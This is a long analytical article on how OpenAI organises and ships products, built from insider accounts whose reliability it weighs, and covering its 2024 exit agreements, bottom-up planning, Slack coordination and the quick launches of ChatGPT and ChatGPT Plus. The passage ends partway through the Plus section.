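# How OpenAI builds and ships: its bottom-up engineering culture in insider accounts, and what it means for safety testing

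## Who has described working at OpenAI, and how reliable are they?

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. It makes ChatGPT, which answers typed questions in ordinary prose and introduced this kind of AI to a mass public after its launch in November 2022. Hundreds of millions of people use the company's products. Since ChatGPT's launch, people who have worked at OpenAI have described a company with little central planning, where staff coordinate over the messaging program Slack, small teams release products within weeks, and engineers work long hours to keep those products running. Some former employees and many outsiders doubt that a company working at this speed can test its models carefully before releasing them.

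Outsiders depend heavily on what current and former employees choose to say about how OpenAI works. Most of these employees had something to gain or lose by talking, and none saw the whole company.

### Research, Applied and the growth of the company

The newsletter writer Gergely (2023) interviewed Evan Morikawa, an OpenAI engineering manager, for *Inside OpenAI* a year after ChatGPT's launch. Morikawa's answers remain one of the clearest outlines of how OpenAI is organized. The company began in 2015, and its stated mission is to make sure artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

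The two parts of the company that matter most here are Research, which trains the models, and Applied, which turns them into products. OpenAI set up Applied in the summer of 2020. Its first job was to build an interface through which other companies' software could use GPT-3, a text-generating model that Research had just finished training. The two remain separate organisations, though the ChatGPT team has researchers working alongside its engineers and designers.

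When Morikawa joined in October 2020, OpenAI had about 150 staff, nearly all of them researchers, and Applied had only a handful of people. Applied still had about 30 engineers in the summer of 2022, when work started on what became ChatGPT. OpenAI launched it on 30 November 2022. By the time of the interview, a year later, ChatGPT had more than 100 million weekly users, Applied had 130 engineers, and the company had roughly 700 staff.

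OpenAI then grew even faster. Calvin French-Owen, a software engineer who published the essay *Reflections on OpenAI* in July 2025, put the staff at a little over 1,000 when he joined in May 2024 and at more than 3,000 a year later. He also wrote that by then he had been there longer than about 70% of his colleagues. The two figures are consistent, since at least two thirds of the people at a company that triples in a year are new.

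This growth limits the usefulness of every account. The company French-Owen described in 2025 was four times the size of the one Morikawa described in 2023, and most of its employees had not worked there in 2023. An accurate description of how OpenAI worked in 2023 may be a poor guide to 2025, and a worse one to 2026.

### The witnesses

The accounts fall into four kinds: essays by former engineers, interviews with current staff, statements by safety researchers who left or protested, and anonymous testimony to reporters.

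**Departed engineers.** French-Owen is the most detailed witness among them. Before joining OpenAI, he co-founded Segment, which sells data infrastructure to businesses. He left OpenAI in June 2025, three weeks before he published, and Entrepreneur's *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI* (2025) gives the same dates of employment. He spent his last three months launching Codex, an AI agent that writes software. The launch team had about 17 people, well under one per cent of the company: eight engineers, four researchers, two designers, two people in sales and marketing, and a product manager. French-Owen called his view "my little window into it" and warned that research, product and sales teams work to very different time horizons. He is a good witness to what a favoured product team did in the spring of 2025, but he had a much poorer view of how Research decides that a model is safe.

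Lenny Bogdonoff described an earlier period in an essay published in June 2026. New Savanna's *Inside ChatGPT, keeping the lights on while bailing out the hold* (2026) reproduces a long extract from it. He joined OpenAI when it had about 250 employees and worked on WebGPT, a research project whose chat interface later became the basis of ChatGPT. He then moved to the ChatGPT team, which grew from fewer than ten people to over 200, and left in 2024 for a venture capital firm.

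Bogdonoff wrote more than three years after the events and got some details wrong. He remembers launching ChatGPT Plus, the first paid subscription, in March 2023, but Gergely's list of releases, compiled that year, dates it to February. He also recalls the company as "on track to hit 2,000" staff a year after he joined, more than the 700 that Morikawa reported in late 2023 or the thousand or so that French-Owen found in May 2024. These mistakes don't discredit his description of what the work was like, since people tend to remember a crisis better than its dates, but his numbers need checking against something written at the time.

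**Staff employed when they spoke.** Morikawa's account covers the longest period of any engineer's in this group, three years in which he went from writing code to managing about half of Applied's engineers. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, gave a long interview to the podcaster Lenny Rachitsky in August 2025. Sulman Choudhry, who leads ChatGPT engineering, and Samir Ahmed, a technical lead, appeared together on The Engineering Leadership Podcast. These people know more than any single departed engineer about how the product side is meant to run. But they also speak on the record as managers who represent their employer and have jobs to fill. Morikawa, for example, described the company's growth to roughly 700 people and added that "we keep on hiring".

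*Six Months @ OpenAI* (2026) is the weakest account. It is an essay by an employee and former startup founder who joined to help start a small team. The writer praises colleagues, speed and freedom to ship, and has no complaints. Because the essay includes no project, date or decision that an outsider could check, it is decent evidence only that some new recruits are happy.

Joshua Achiam (2023) was more careful to disclose his interests. He posted a long thread defending Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, in the days after the board had fired and then reinstated him. Early in the thread, Achiam said that he worked at OpenAI, had "financial upside" from doing so, and did not mind if readers discounted his views accordingly. He also disclosed that in 2019 he had firmly opposed selling AI commercially. He still had a financial interest in the company, but few others who gave accounts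 while working there have been as direct about theirs.

**Safety staff.** Jan Leike led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. He resigned in May 2024 and complained that OpenAI was putting "shiny products" ahead of safety, Windows Central reported. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in the governance division, left in the same period. That August, he told Fortune (2024) that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained. He attributed the departures to people "individually giving up", not to a coordinated walkout.

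Kokotajlo also helped organise an open letter in June 2024. According to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind, a rival laboratory, signed it. They said that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risk. Platformer complained that the signatories gave so few details. Sherwood News noticed this too, and found one specific allegation in the accompanying press coverage, Kokotajlo's statement that some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time.

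These witnesses understood safety work far better than the product engineers did. But they were leaving in protest, which gave them reason to justify their decision. Their evidence on motives and priorities is partisan in roughly the same way as the managers'.

**Anonymous testimony.** Reporters have also relied on employees who would not give their names. The Atlantic reported in November 2023, in a passage the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, that many employees, including some in safety roles, did not realise ChatGPT had launched. One unnamed employee said that others ran a betting pool on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT passed a million users within five days.

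Readers can't tell where in the company an anonymous source worked, when they left or whom they disliked, and have to trust that the reporter asked. But an anonymous employee can say things that a named one can't safely say. The Atlantic's anecdote is also a reason for caution about all the other accounts. If people in safety roles could miss the launch of ChatGPT when OpenAI had a few hundred staff, then an engineer's statement that they "never saw" a safety problem at a company of 3,000 is only weak evidence that there were none.

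### Shares and the exit agreements of 2024

Until May 2024 there was a particular reason to distrust the silence, and perhaps the praise, of people who had left OpenAI.

OpenAI employees often receive most of their expected pay as equity, a stake in the company that "vests" over time. Staff assume that vested equity is theirs, as wages would be. On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing staff had to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company, and that even admitting the agreement existed would break it (quoted in Willison, 2024). People who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

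Altman apologised the next day, writing that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then obtained the paperwork. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a separation letter that gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release or lose their vested units. Altman himself had signed the incorporation documents of the company that handles the equity on 10 April 2023. Those documents gave OpenAI wide discretion to cancel equity and to stop people selling it. Kwon told staff that the provision had existed since 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month before the story broke.

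OpenAI put considerable pressure on departing employees to sign. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another two weeks, an OpenAI representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". After another employee refused the first agreement and hired a lawyer, the company stopped threatening to cancel his equity and warned instead that he would be shut out of future share sales.

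That second threat matters because OpenAI is a private company, so its staff can't sell shares on a stock exchange. They wait for a "tender offer", an occasional sale that the company arranges with investors. An employee who can never take part in one has equity they can't sell, however much it is worth on paper. OpenAI could exclude employees this way and still say truthfully that it had not taken back anyone's equity.

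OpenAI gave way on most of this within weeks:

- On 23 May 2024 it told former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel vested units, whether or not they had signed. It dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released most past employees from it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) noted the exception, which was for agreements where the promise not to criticise was "mutual".
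- In June it changed the rules for share sales. Newsio (2024), carrying a report by CNBC, said that former employees would now take part on the same terms as current ones, including those who had gone to competitors. Current staff would still come first if holders wanted to sell more shares than investors had agreed to buy.
- That December, Fortune (2024) described a sale under the looser rules and pointed out that it might even let the heads of Anthropic, a rival that former OpenAI staff founded, sell any OpenAI shares they still owned.

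Whistleblowers also told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman that August with concerns that the agreements might be stopping staff from making legally protected reports to regulators. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan (2024) raised the bans on criticism in their own letter, which also cited the staff's open letter.

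OpenAI still has some of its old leverage over former staff. OpenAI (2025) stated on 16 July 2025 that nobody may transfer its equity without its written consent. The essayist Gwern, a persistent critic, argued that the company had therefore kept the power to forbid former staff ever to sell. In a public discussion that same week, an OpenAI employee had replied to him that the company had fixed the exclusion from share sales, but agreed that holders still could not sell to whomever they liked outside those sales. The two positions are compatible because OpenAI changed its policy but kept its legal control. A former employee with a large holding therefore still needs the company's cooperation to sell it.

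How this affects each account depends on its date. A former employee who said nothing before May 2024 may have been content or may have been bound by the old terms, and outsiders can't tell which. French-Owen left a year after the change and Bogdonoff wrote two years after it, so there are no good grounds for saying that fear of losing vested shares dictated what they wrote. Ordinary confidentiality still applied, though, and French-Owen promised his readers no trade secrets. Kokotajlo's testimony gains some weight because he refused additional confidentiality terms when he left, which then put his equity at risk.

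### The argument over French-Owen's essay

French-Owen's account has had more public scrutiny than any other insider account. Most of that scrutiny took place on Hacker News, a discussion forum popular with programmers. The mirror site frontpage preserves several hours of the debate.

The first commenter found the essay suspiciously rosy and wondered whether OpenAI had planted it to attract recruits, since Meta had hired away some of its best people. The timing gave this some support. Entrepreneur reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff a few weeks earlier that the company was rethinking pay in response to the poaching. Others took the thank-yous at the end as a sign that French-Owen wanted to stay on good terms with the company, or guessed that he still owned shares. One called the essay a puff piece. Another wrote that nobody sensible criticises an employer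 in public, because it can only hurt a career.

People who knew French-Owen defended him. One commenter who had been at Segment said he had always picked his own projects and worked at them with great intensity, so the Codex sprint was in character. Another called him one of the most authentic people he had worked with in tech. The first also pointed out that Segment had sold for $3.2 billion, which makes French-Owen unlikely to slant his account for the sake of a shareholding. A sceptic answered that rich people respond to incentives like anyone else, and may want connections or funding for their next company.

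Nobody in the thread produced evidence that OpenAI had prompted the essay. The testimonials support French-Owen's sincerity, but the more important concern is that a sincere person can still give a lopsided account. He had enjoyed himself, had worked on a successful project, and wrote that the quality of the work might well draw him back. His criticisms were mostly technical, covering unreliable tests, duplicated code, and the cloud services OpenAI rents from Microsoft. He said almost nothing against any named colleague or leadership decision.

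In the most useful comment on the thread, one commenter pointed out that each virtue French-Owen listed has a downside, without judging his honesty. Some people feel rudderless at a company where ideas come from below, and a company that changes direction quickly may seem to lack a consistent vision to the people who have to change course. The commenter was also unimpressed by French-Owen's assurance that everyone he met was trying to do the right thing, since that is true at nearly every company that ends up making questionable decisions.

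Another reader commented on French-Owen's remark that safety was "more of a thing" than critics supposed. French-Owen had added that he saw more work on practical risks, such as abuse, self-harm and help with bioweapons, than on theoretical ones, such as an AI seeking power. Those critics were concerned about the theoretical risks, so he partly agreed with them. This also partly reconciles his account with Kokotajlo's. Many people could be building safeguards for ChatGPT in 2025 even though the group working on AGI safety had shrunk by nearly half by August 2024.

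The press was as divided as the forum. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Reflections on OpenAI*, welcomed the essay as "absolutely crammed with detail" that he had not seen described elsewhere. Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI's Culture of Secrets and Chaos* presented it as something close to an exposé. These opposite readings are probably a good sign, because they mean the essay contains facts as well as opinions.

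### Five questions to put to a claim

Judging each claim separately, using a few simple questions, works better than believing or dismissing everything from any of the four kinds of witness.

1. **Did the speaker see it?** French-Owen was awake until 4 a.m. deploying Codex and can say so. Kokotajlo's allegation about Bing was a report of what other employees believed. It may have been right, but it was second-hand.

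2. **When was it true, and when did the speaker write it down?** French-Owen asked for the next quarter's roadmap when he arrived and heard that none existed. By the time he left, one did. Anyone who quotes the first half of that and drops the second gets the company of 2025 wrong.

3. **Is it specific enough to be wrong?** "Seven weeks from the first lines of code to launch" can turn out to be false. "Teams move extremely quickly" can't, really.

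4. **Does it cut against the speaker's interest?** French-Owen, who admired the company, wrote that most of its safety work goes unpublished and that OpenAI should release more of it. That is worth more than his praise. With critics the test runs the other way, and what counts is anything they concede in OpenAI's favour.

5. **Does a different kind of witness confirm it?** Two managers from the same product team hardly count as two witnesses. Even French-Owen and the serving managers overlap: he singled out for praise a ChatGPT engineering manager named Sulman, apparently the Choudhry of the podcast. The exit agreements are the best-confirmed story of the whole set. Unnamed former employees described them, Vox published the documents, and then Kwon, who had every reason to deny it, acknowledged that the provision had been there since 2019.

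## Who decides what gets built, and how do teams coordinate?

French-Owen could not find a quarterly roadmap at OpenAI in 2024. At most large software companies, that document shows who decides what gets built. It lists what each team intends to release and by when, and senior people argue over it before they approve it. At OpenAI he found a "strong bias to action", which he explained as "you can just do things", in a passage that Gizmodo quoted. He thought this suited the work. According to Windows Central's *Inside OpenAI’s Slack-driven evolution*, he argued that nobody can tell in advance which ideas will prove fruitful, so OpenAI had no grand "master plan" and worked out what to do next as research produced results. Fidji Simo wrote in *Joining OpenAI at 10*, which she posted in December 2025 after four months as a senior executive, that OpenAI never had a plan to build a consumer business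 or an enterprise one.

A roadmap did exist by the time he left, and managers have since described regular planning, but they still say most projects start with the people who will do them. Both are probably true, because setting goals, starting projects and allocating computing power are separate decisions, made in different parts of the company.

### From a prototype to a project

French-Owen described small groups that started work without asking permission, and teams that formed around whatever showed promise. Sulman Choudhry, ChatGPT's head of engineering, described a similar process in more detail in *Inside OpenAI's Engineering Culture*, a March interview with the newsletter writer Gregor Ojstersek (2026). Someone with an idea builds a rough working version and shows colleagues a demo or short video instead of writing a long proposal. The colleagues then discuss whether the idea excites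 them, why it matters, and what committing fully to it would involve. An existing team takes on the idea at first, and OpenAI creates a dedicated team once the idea shows strong potential.

Teams can also use prototypes to settle arguments. Choudhry told a podcast about an engineering manager whose team had spent too long debating two ways to solve a problem. The manager built both with AI and posted them side by side on Slack with their performance figures, and the debate ended. Choudhry said that writing code used to be the most expensive way to break such a deadlock and had become the cheapest. His remarks appear in Metacast's *How OpenAI’s engineering org is reshaping teams, roles and workflows* (2026), a machine transcript of the episode.

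Codex, the coding agent, is the best-documented project of this kind. French-Owen remembered three or four prototypes circulating before the company decided to push for a launch. Choudhry described three to five efforts, depending on how you count, some inside the ChatGPT organization and some outside it. OpenAI then merged them. Both men were close to the project and agree on the outline, but it is still unclear who chose the winning direction. French-Owen wrote that "we decided", and Choudhry spoke of "making the call to converge".

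Once a product has users, its backers have to show results. Choudhry told Ojstersek that he looks at how many people use it, how much they benefit, and whether it fits the company's long-term aims. OpenAI may keep funding a promising idea that few people use, and may drop a popular one that doesn't fit. So a team can start a project on its own authority, but can't keep it going indefinitely that way.

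Some projects also start from above. ChatGPT's search feature began when OpenAI gave about half a dozen people from different professions a month or two to work on ChatGPT's lack of up-to-date information. *Six Months @ OpenAI* likewise describes recruitment to a team with "a very specific goal". In both cases someone had chosen the goal before the team existed, and the team was free to decide how to reach it.

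The promotion system French-Owen described gives people a reason to start projects. He wrote that OpenAI had historically promoted leaders mainly for having good ideas and carrying them out, and that many very capable leaders were poor at presenting to the whole company or at office politics. His account flatters his former bosses and is hard to check, but it fits with Choudhry's remark that OpenAI encourages newly hired managers to start by writing code, and that some decide to stay in that role.

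### One owner for each project

According to Choudhry, OpenAI names a directly responsible individual, or DRI, for every project. This person sees all of the work, makes the decisions and answers for the result. Choudhry joked that he had worked at companies where the DRI was a list of people, with one for engineering, another for design and so on, which he thinks defeats the purpose.

The DRI is often not the most senior person on the team and can come from any profession. Choudhry said that OpenAI looks for whoever is closest to the problem, knows most about it and cares most about solving it. That person must be willing to take risks and set a course, and humble enough to change it when it proves wrong. Choudhry added that a DRI has to be able to fail without punishment, because otherwise nobody would volunteer for a risky project. He said that OpenAI has had its "fair share" of projects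 that went badly and tries to end them before they reach diminishing returns.

Having one owner saves a lot of negotiation because everyone knows who will settle a disagreement between, say, a designer and an engineer. But OpenAI deliberately gives authority over a project to the person most enthusiastic about it, who may be the last to notice that it should stop or wait. The safeguard Choudhry describes is the DRI's own openness to feedback. That depends on the DRI's character, and outsiders can't judge how well OpenAI selects for it.

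A DRI also can't decide which of five rival projects should continue. Choudhry said that OpenAI deliberately delays that choice because imposing order too early can kill good ideas. He has often found that teams that seem to be duplicating work are tackling different versions of a problem, or slightly different problems, and only need to compare notes at the right moment. He said some people inside call the company a "chaos factory", which he did not think was necessarily a bad thing.

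### What the leaders decide

In Research, individuals have a lot of freedom to choose what to try, but much less control over which experiments get the resources to run. French-Owen wrote that colleagues thought of each researcher as a "mini-executive". In a passage that Willison quoted, he explained that most ideas start as small experiments and the promising ones go into a bigger training run.

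Leaders control the computing power that bigger runs need. In Core Memory's podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (December 2025), Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said that every one to two months he and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, go through a spreadsheet of about 300 research projects, try to understand each one and rank them all. They tell staff the priorities and enforce them by deciding how much computing power each project gets. Research had about 500 people at the time, or fewer than two per project.

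Chen said the hardest part of his job was telling people that OpenAI couldn't fund their project for now. He also said that exploratory work gets more computing power in total than training the models themselves. He had reason to make his job sound orderly, but he volunteered that researchers try to strike "backroom deals" for processors. A researcher can therefore start almost any small project without permission, but needs the approval of two people to make it large.

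Applied, the product side, works toward measurable goals. Choudhry said on the podcast that OpenAI plans by the year, the quarter and sometimes the month, defining what success would look like and how to measure it. Longer-term plans are vaguer. Groups then work out for themselves how to reach the goals, a process Choudhry called chaotic "by design". The ChatGPT teams seem to have written targets but no fixed list of features. This would resolve an apparent contradiction in Choudhry's interviews, since Ojstersek reported that these teams have no detailed roadmap.

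Both of Choudhry's interviews include the figure of 80%, but it refers to different things. In the newsletter, around 80% of ideas come from the bottom up. On the podcast, released five days later, maybe 80% of the company's "bets" line up with the goals for the year. Both could be right, because an engineer can come up with an idea that serves a target the leaders chose. But 80% is probably a rule of thumb, since it is used for two different claims within a week, and I would not treat either figure as a measurement.

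OpenAI also changes its plans when circumstances change. Choudhry said that the company is "not beholden" to a plan once a better one appears, and French-Owen had written that it "changes direction on a dime". French-Owen admired this because he thought it better to do the right thing as new information came in than to stay on course just because there was a plan. Engineers can also change teams quickly. When the Codex team needed experienced ChatGPT engineers to meet its launch date, he wrote, it asked their managers and had two of them the next day, without waiting for the next planning round. The company's structure changes often as well. Choudhry welcomes new engineers almost every week with a slide of it, and about two times in three he has to tell them that the slide is out of date.

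Sometimes a change of direction comes from the top and applies to everyone. In early December 2025 Altman declared a "code red", telling staff that it was a critical time for ChatGPT and that other plans, including advertising, would have to wait. Fortune (2025) reported that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, called the alert "a way of forcing company focus" and acknowledged that this mattered because OpenAI's headcount and list of projects had grown so much. The alert shows that OpenAI hasn't given up central direction, though it probably wouldn't have needed a code red if it had already had enough.

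The code red also shows how differently Research and Applied can talk about the same moment. In the interview published that week, recorded a few days after Google released Gemini 3, Chen said it was important not to get caught up in competition, because finding the next big method matters more than leading for a few weeks. He was talking about research that takes years, while Altman's concern was a product that people could stop using the next day.

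Power at the top may have become more concentrated since then. The August 2026 podcast *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner* described Greg Brockman, the company's president and co-founder, as its emerging central decision maker. By then OpenAI had also shortened its list of projects.

### Working through Slack

French-Owen received about ten emails in his year at OpenAI. Everything else happened on Slack, which he found very distracting for anyone disorganized but workable for people who chose their channels and notifications with care. Altman, Brockman and other executives regularly joined in, so an engineer could see what the leaders thought, and sometimes get an answer from them, without going through layers of managers.

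The drawback is that a decision can be hard to find later, because it sits in a long stream of messages. Gizmodo's reporter inferred that someone who missed a key message might miss a product launch. French-Owen did not describe this, although it resembles The Atlantic's story of staff who did not notice that ChatGPT had come out.

Access to Slack was also uneven, because OpenAI had several workspaces with different permissions. It guarded revenue and spending figures especially closely. French-Owen couldn't tell people in detail what he was working on, and he regularly read news about OpenAI in the press before the company announced it internally. The secrecy is understandable, since rivals and reporters follow the company closely, but it makes coordination harder when teams rely on people noticing each other's work and joining in.

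Altman complained in a November 2025 video that Slack produces "fake work", according to IBTimes UK, but less than a month later he hired Slack's chief executive, Denise Dresser, to run OpenAI's sales to businesses. Staff can also use Slack to ask OpenAI's Codex questions about the company's systems. In December 2025, OpenAI presented this as a way for non-technical staff to get help without taking up engineers' time in meetings.

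Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in August 2026 that many employees connect their ChatGPT to Slack, and that people really dislike it when a coworker's ChatGPT asks them for help, even with a task they would happily do if the coworker asked (reposted in Willison, 2026). His remark suggests that much of the coordination at OpenAI still depends on people doing each other favors.

### One shared codebase

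French-Owen was most critical of the code. OpenAI keeps most of it in one giant repository that many teams change at once, and most of it is in Python. No central committee decides how the parts should fit together. *OpenAI Engineer Quits, Says Company Is Pure Chaos Inside*, by the journalist Victor Tangermann, quotes him as writing that whichever team plans to do a piece of work usually makes the technical decisions too. As a result, he saw about half a dozen libraries, or packages of reusable code, for jobs such as managing queues of tasks, because nobody told teams not to write their own and asking around would have taken time.

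Code quality varied as well. Engineers with ten years at Google wrote libraries that could serve enormous numbers of users, while researchers fresh from a PhD left behind throwaway files from their experiments. OpenAI did not enforce a common coding style, and French-Owen called the main server program "a bit of a dumping ground". Things broke often or took too long to run, including the automated tests that check new code. TechCrunch reported in *A former OpenAI engineer describes what it's really like to work there* that, according to French-Owen, senior engineering managers knew about these problems and were working on them.

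These tests check whether the software works. Separate staff, with their own rules, test how people might misuse a model.

AI has since put more strain on the same systems. OpenAI said in December 2025 that more than 92% of its technical staff used Codex, that those who did merged about 70% more code changes, and that Codex reviewed every change. In March 2026 Choudhry said that engineers had become up to ten times more productive, judged by the amount of code they submit. Later that year The Information, citing two people with knowledge of the situation, reported that many engineers had gone from two or three changes a day to more than ten, and that the volume had caused outages in the systems that manage the codebase.

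These figures measure different things at different times, and counting code is a poor way to measure useful work, but all three point the same way. Choudhry said the bottleneck had moved from writing code to testing it and releasing it safely, which had not yet sped up as much. He said this while describing how well things were going, which makes it more believable.

Engineering Leadership, Ojstersek's newsletter, also covered the engineers who build the infrastructure underneath OpenAI's products. They try to understand every line of code, because a single mistake can stop other teams from working or users from reaching a product. They accept that AI has sped up their work less than it has the product teams' work.

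### The Codex team and new recruits in 2026

The Codex team has taken the habits French-Owen described further than any other group on record. In February 2026 it had about 40 people, up from the 17 or so who launched the product the year before. In *How OpenAI's Codex Team Works and Leverages AI* (Ojstersek, 2026), team lead Thibault Sottiaux says that its most successful projects usually come from two or three people, and that a single engineer sometimes plans, builds, launches and publicizes a whole feature. The team holds few meetings, and they are mostly spontaneous. It expects new engineers to ship code on their first day, while an ordinary company might allow a week.

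The Codex team has two designers and one product manager, who decides what users need and what to fix first. Choudhry said the usual ratio elsewhere is one product manager to about eight engineers, compared with about one to thirty across the ChatGPT teams. To keep up, the Codex manager has Codex read user feedback and sort bug reports. In a one-hour session where the whole team tested the app, he ranked and assigned more than 100 problems as they came in, and the team fixed most of them within a day.

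The team also writes very little down before it starts. Its product lead and its head of developer experience said in an interview with Yang (2026), *How OpenAI's Codex Team Builds with Codex*, that their specifications run to about ten bullet points. At many companies, a specification, which tells engineers what to build, is a long document that several departments have to approve. Two or three people designing and building the same thing don't need much of one. But people outside the group have much less to read if they want to know what it is about to release.

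The team sets concrete milestones up to eight weeks ahead and keeps a long-term picture of where AI models are going. It avoids plans for six to twelve months out because coding tools change too fast for those to hold. An OpenAI researcher gave the product lead this advice, so the habit may extend into parts of Research, but the infrastructure engineers are cautious, so it doesn't extend to the whole company. The ChatGPT group also used to work differently from the rest of the company. Morikawa told Gergely in 2023 that it ran rather like a separate startup.

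People outside engineering have started building things too. Dylan Vassallo, an OpenAI engineer, said on StaffEng's *A look inside an engineering team @OpenAI with Dylan Vassallo* that recruiters and human resources staff now build their own working dashboards. He was impressed and wants to let this continue.

Accounts from new recruits are less detailed and mostly favorable. In *Why I joined OpenAI*, Brendan Gregg (2026), a well-known specialist in computer performance, called the scale "extreme" and the growth "mind-boggling", and contrasted OpenAI with more mature companies of similar size. He wrote this as he started the job, so it is better evidence of why an experienced engineer would join than of what he found there.

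Anonymous reviews are more mixed. On Glassdoor's *Interesting work and development, but long hours and stress* (2026), a reviewer in June praised the culture and teammates but found the pace tiring. Another, in May, gave the company one star out of five and called the leadership "extremely reactive", complaining that it changed course in response to competitors and did not trust its own plan. Nobody can check who wrote either review. But the unhappy reviewer and French-Owen seem to describe the same habit of changing course, and they disagree mainly about whether it is good.

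### Does no roadmap mean no direction?

Online discussion of French-Owen's essay included the worry that a company with no fixed plan may also have no consistent aim. One commenter also doubted his claim that the best ideas tend to win, arguing that companies that call themselves flat and meritocratic often have hidden structures that favor some people over others. The commenter cited Valve, a video game company famous for having no formal hierarchy, where current and former staff have complained about how this works in practice.

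OpenAI does have a direction. Its leaders set targets, rank research projects, hand out computing power and can order the whole company to concentrate on one product. Staff who feel rudderless may be unhappy about how often the direction changes, or about not having a say in it. The complaint about hidden power is harder to dismiss. When nobody needs permission to start a project, much depends on who can get processors, engineers or an executive's attention for it, and an organization chart doesn't show that. French-Owen joked, quoting a friend, that the company "runs on twitter vibes", because a viral post about OpenAI would probably reach someone there who would consider it. An outsider with a large following may therefore sometimes have more influence than an employee without one.

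A second problem is that people choose work that interests them. French-Owen wrote that most research gets done by "nerd-sniping" a researcher, meaning getting them interested in a particular problem. He added that a problem considered boring or solved probably won't get worked on. One use of a roadmap is to assign dull jobs to people who would not have volunteered for them.

Some permanent teams in Choudhry's organization look after the core ChatGPT experience, and others look after shared needs such as reliability and speed, whatever new ideas are in fashion. Project teams can also become permanent, as the one working on personalization did. Removing products and features is harder. Choudhry said that OpenAI had ended up with several products that were all becoming agents, each with a slightly different approach, and that it was only starting to get good at "unshipping" features, a practice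 he had learned at Instagram.

Permanent teams aren't always in place before they are needed, either. Ojstersek wrote that the infrastructure groups try to anticipate needs before they become obvious, and gave the example of hiring the author of WebRTC, a standard for live audio and video, to lead a real-time communication team. But in the podcast transcript, Choudhry said that a product team had to launch a voice feature that depended on this technology when OpenAI had "absolutely no expertise" in it. The product team did a "fairly reasonable job", and OpenAI set up a team to build the shared infrastructure properly only afterwards.

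## How did small teams launch products in weeks?

Some of OpenAI's biggest products, ChatGPT, the ChatGPT Plus subscription and Codex, began the same way as the voice feature. A small group launches a first version, and if people use it, the company builds permanent teams and sturdier systems around it. People who worked on these products say that ChatGPT took ten days and Codex seven weeks, and that the target for Plus was under ten days. The times for ChatGPT and Codex are probably about right, but both depend heavily on what counts as the start.

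### ChatGPT, 2022

In the summer of 2022, Applied's engineers worked as one team on several products, including the programming interface for GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E 2. Every product ran from the same code on the same cluster of servers. OpenAI built ChatGPT separately. Morikawa told Gergely that a few engineers, designers and researchers took over a room with Greg Brockman, and that the company gave them an empty code repository and a new cluster. Everyone worked on site, and managers moved the desks so the group sat together. Since the group shared no code or servers with the other products, it couldn't break them and had fewer colleagues to consult.

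Applied had already done this in 2020, when a handful of engineers built the first version of the API in a new repository on a new cluster. Morikawa called the pattern a "fractal startup" and expected to repeat it for any new kind of product.

Morikawa considered it even more important to have researchers on the team. A product request such as "make the answers shorter" requires someone to adjust the model. Most of ChatGPT's researchers came from the post-training group, which shapes a model's behavior after the main training run. They ran their own A/B tests, giving two groups of users different versions and comparing the results. Morikawa said web browsing and code execution reached users quickly because both started as research ideas among people who already worked beside the engineers.

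Nick Turley's account, in Lenny's Podcast's *Nick Turley*, starts earlier. OpenAI wanted a consumer product because every model change broke the apps that outside developers had built, and because it heard what users thought only through those developers. So it held a hackathon, where staff built quick experiments with GPT-4, which had recently finished training. These included a coding tool and a bot that joined meetings, but people who tried the specialized tools kept wanting to use them for everything else.

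After a couple of months of prototypes, the same volunteers decided to release something open-ended. One came from the supercomputing team and had once built an iPhone app. Another was a researcher who had written some server code. Turley told the group it would ship in ten days, and it did.

Those ten days therefore cover only the last stage. They exclude the months of prototypes, the training of GPT-3.5 (the model behind the first ChatGPT) and the work on the chat interface, which came from WebGPT, a project already more than a year and a half old. In the essay excerpted by New Savanna, Bogdonoff admits that most of his colleagues did not see why the interface mattered.

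The group also expected very little of the product, so it could leave a lot out. It planned to launch "Chat with GPT-3.5", as the product was then called, before the holidays, collect data on how people used it and then wind it down. Staff even put "low-key research preview" on laptop stickers, according to a passage about the launch that Willison quoted. Lenny's Newsletter's *Inside ChatGPT* lists the lack of a waitlist among the accidental decisions that turned out to matter. A waitlist would have let OpenAI limit new users to the number its servers could handle.

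ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January. Bogdonoff wrote that nearly every early decision about its infrastructure eventually broke. Some of the counters that number database entries reached their limit and restarted. Researchers lost processors to the product, and the whole company had to work around the shortage. He recalled that the biggest unexpected drain on the team was abuse and misuse it had not designed for.

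That last remark comes closer than anything else these engineers said to naming a step that the launch skipped. Turley's view suggests that the team could not have done much better. He said that the makers of ordinary software know what it will do before they release it, but much of what an AI model can do emerges only in use, so its makers have to watch people use it to learn about its value and risks. That is a fair point about the stranger uses of ChatGPT, but a weaker excuse for the rest, since anyone running a free service on the internet should expect some people to abuse it.

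### ChatGPT Plus, early 2023

OpenAI added a subscription because ChatGPT kept going down under the traffic. In remarks Willison quoted, Turley told Rachitsky that he had "this kind of panic attack" over how badly the company needed one. He presumably hoped that subscriptions would help pay for servers and let OpenAI give paying users priority when capacity ran short.

Bogdonoff, who worked on it, wrote that the company's previous paid consumer product had taken weeks of planning and development, and that the goal this time was to ship within single-digit days without downtime. He doesn't say how many days the work took.

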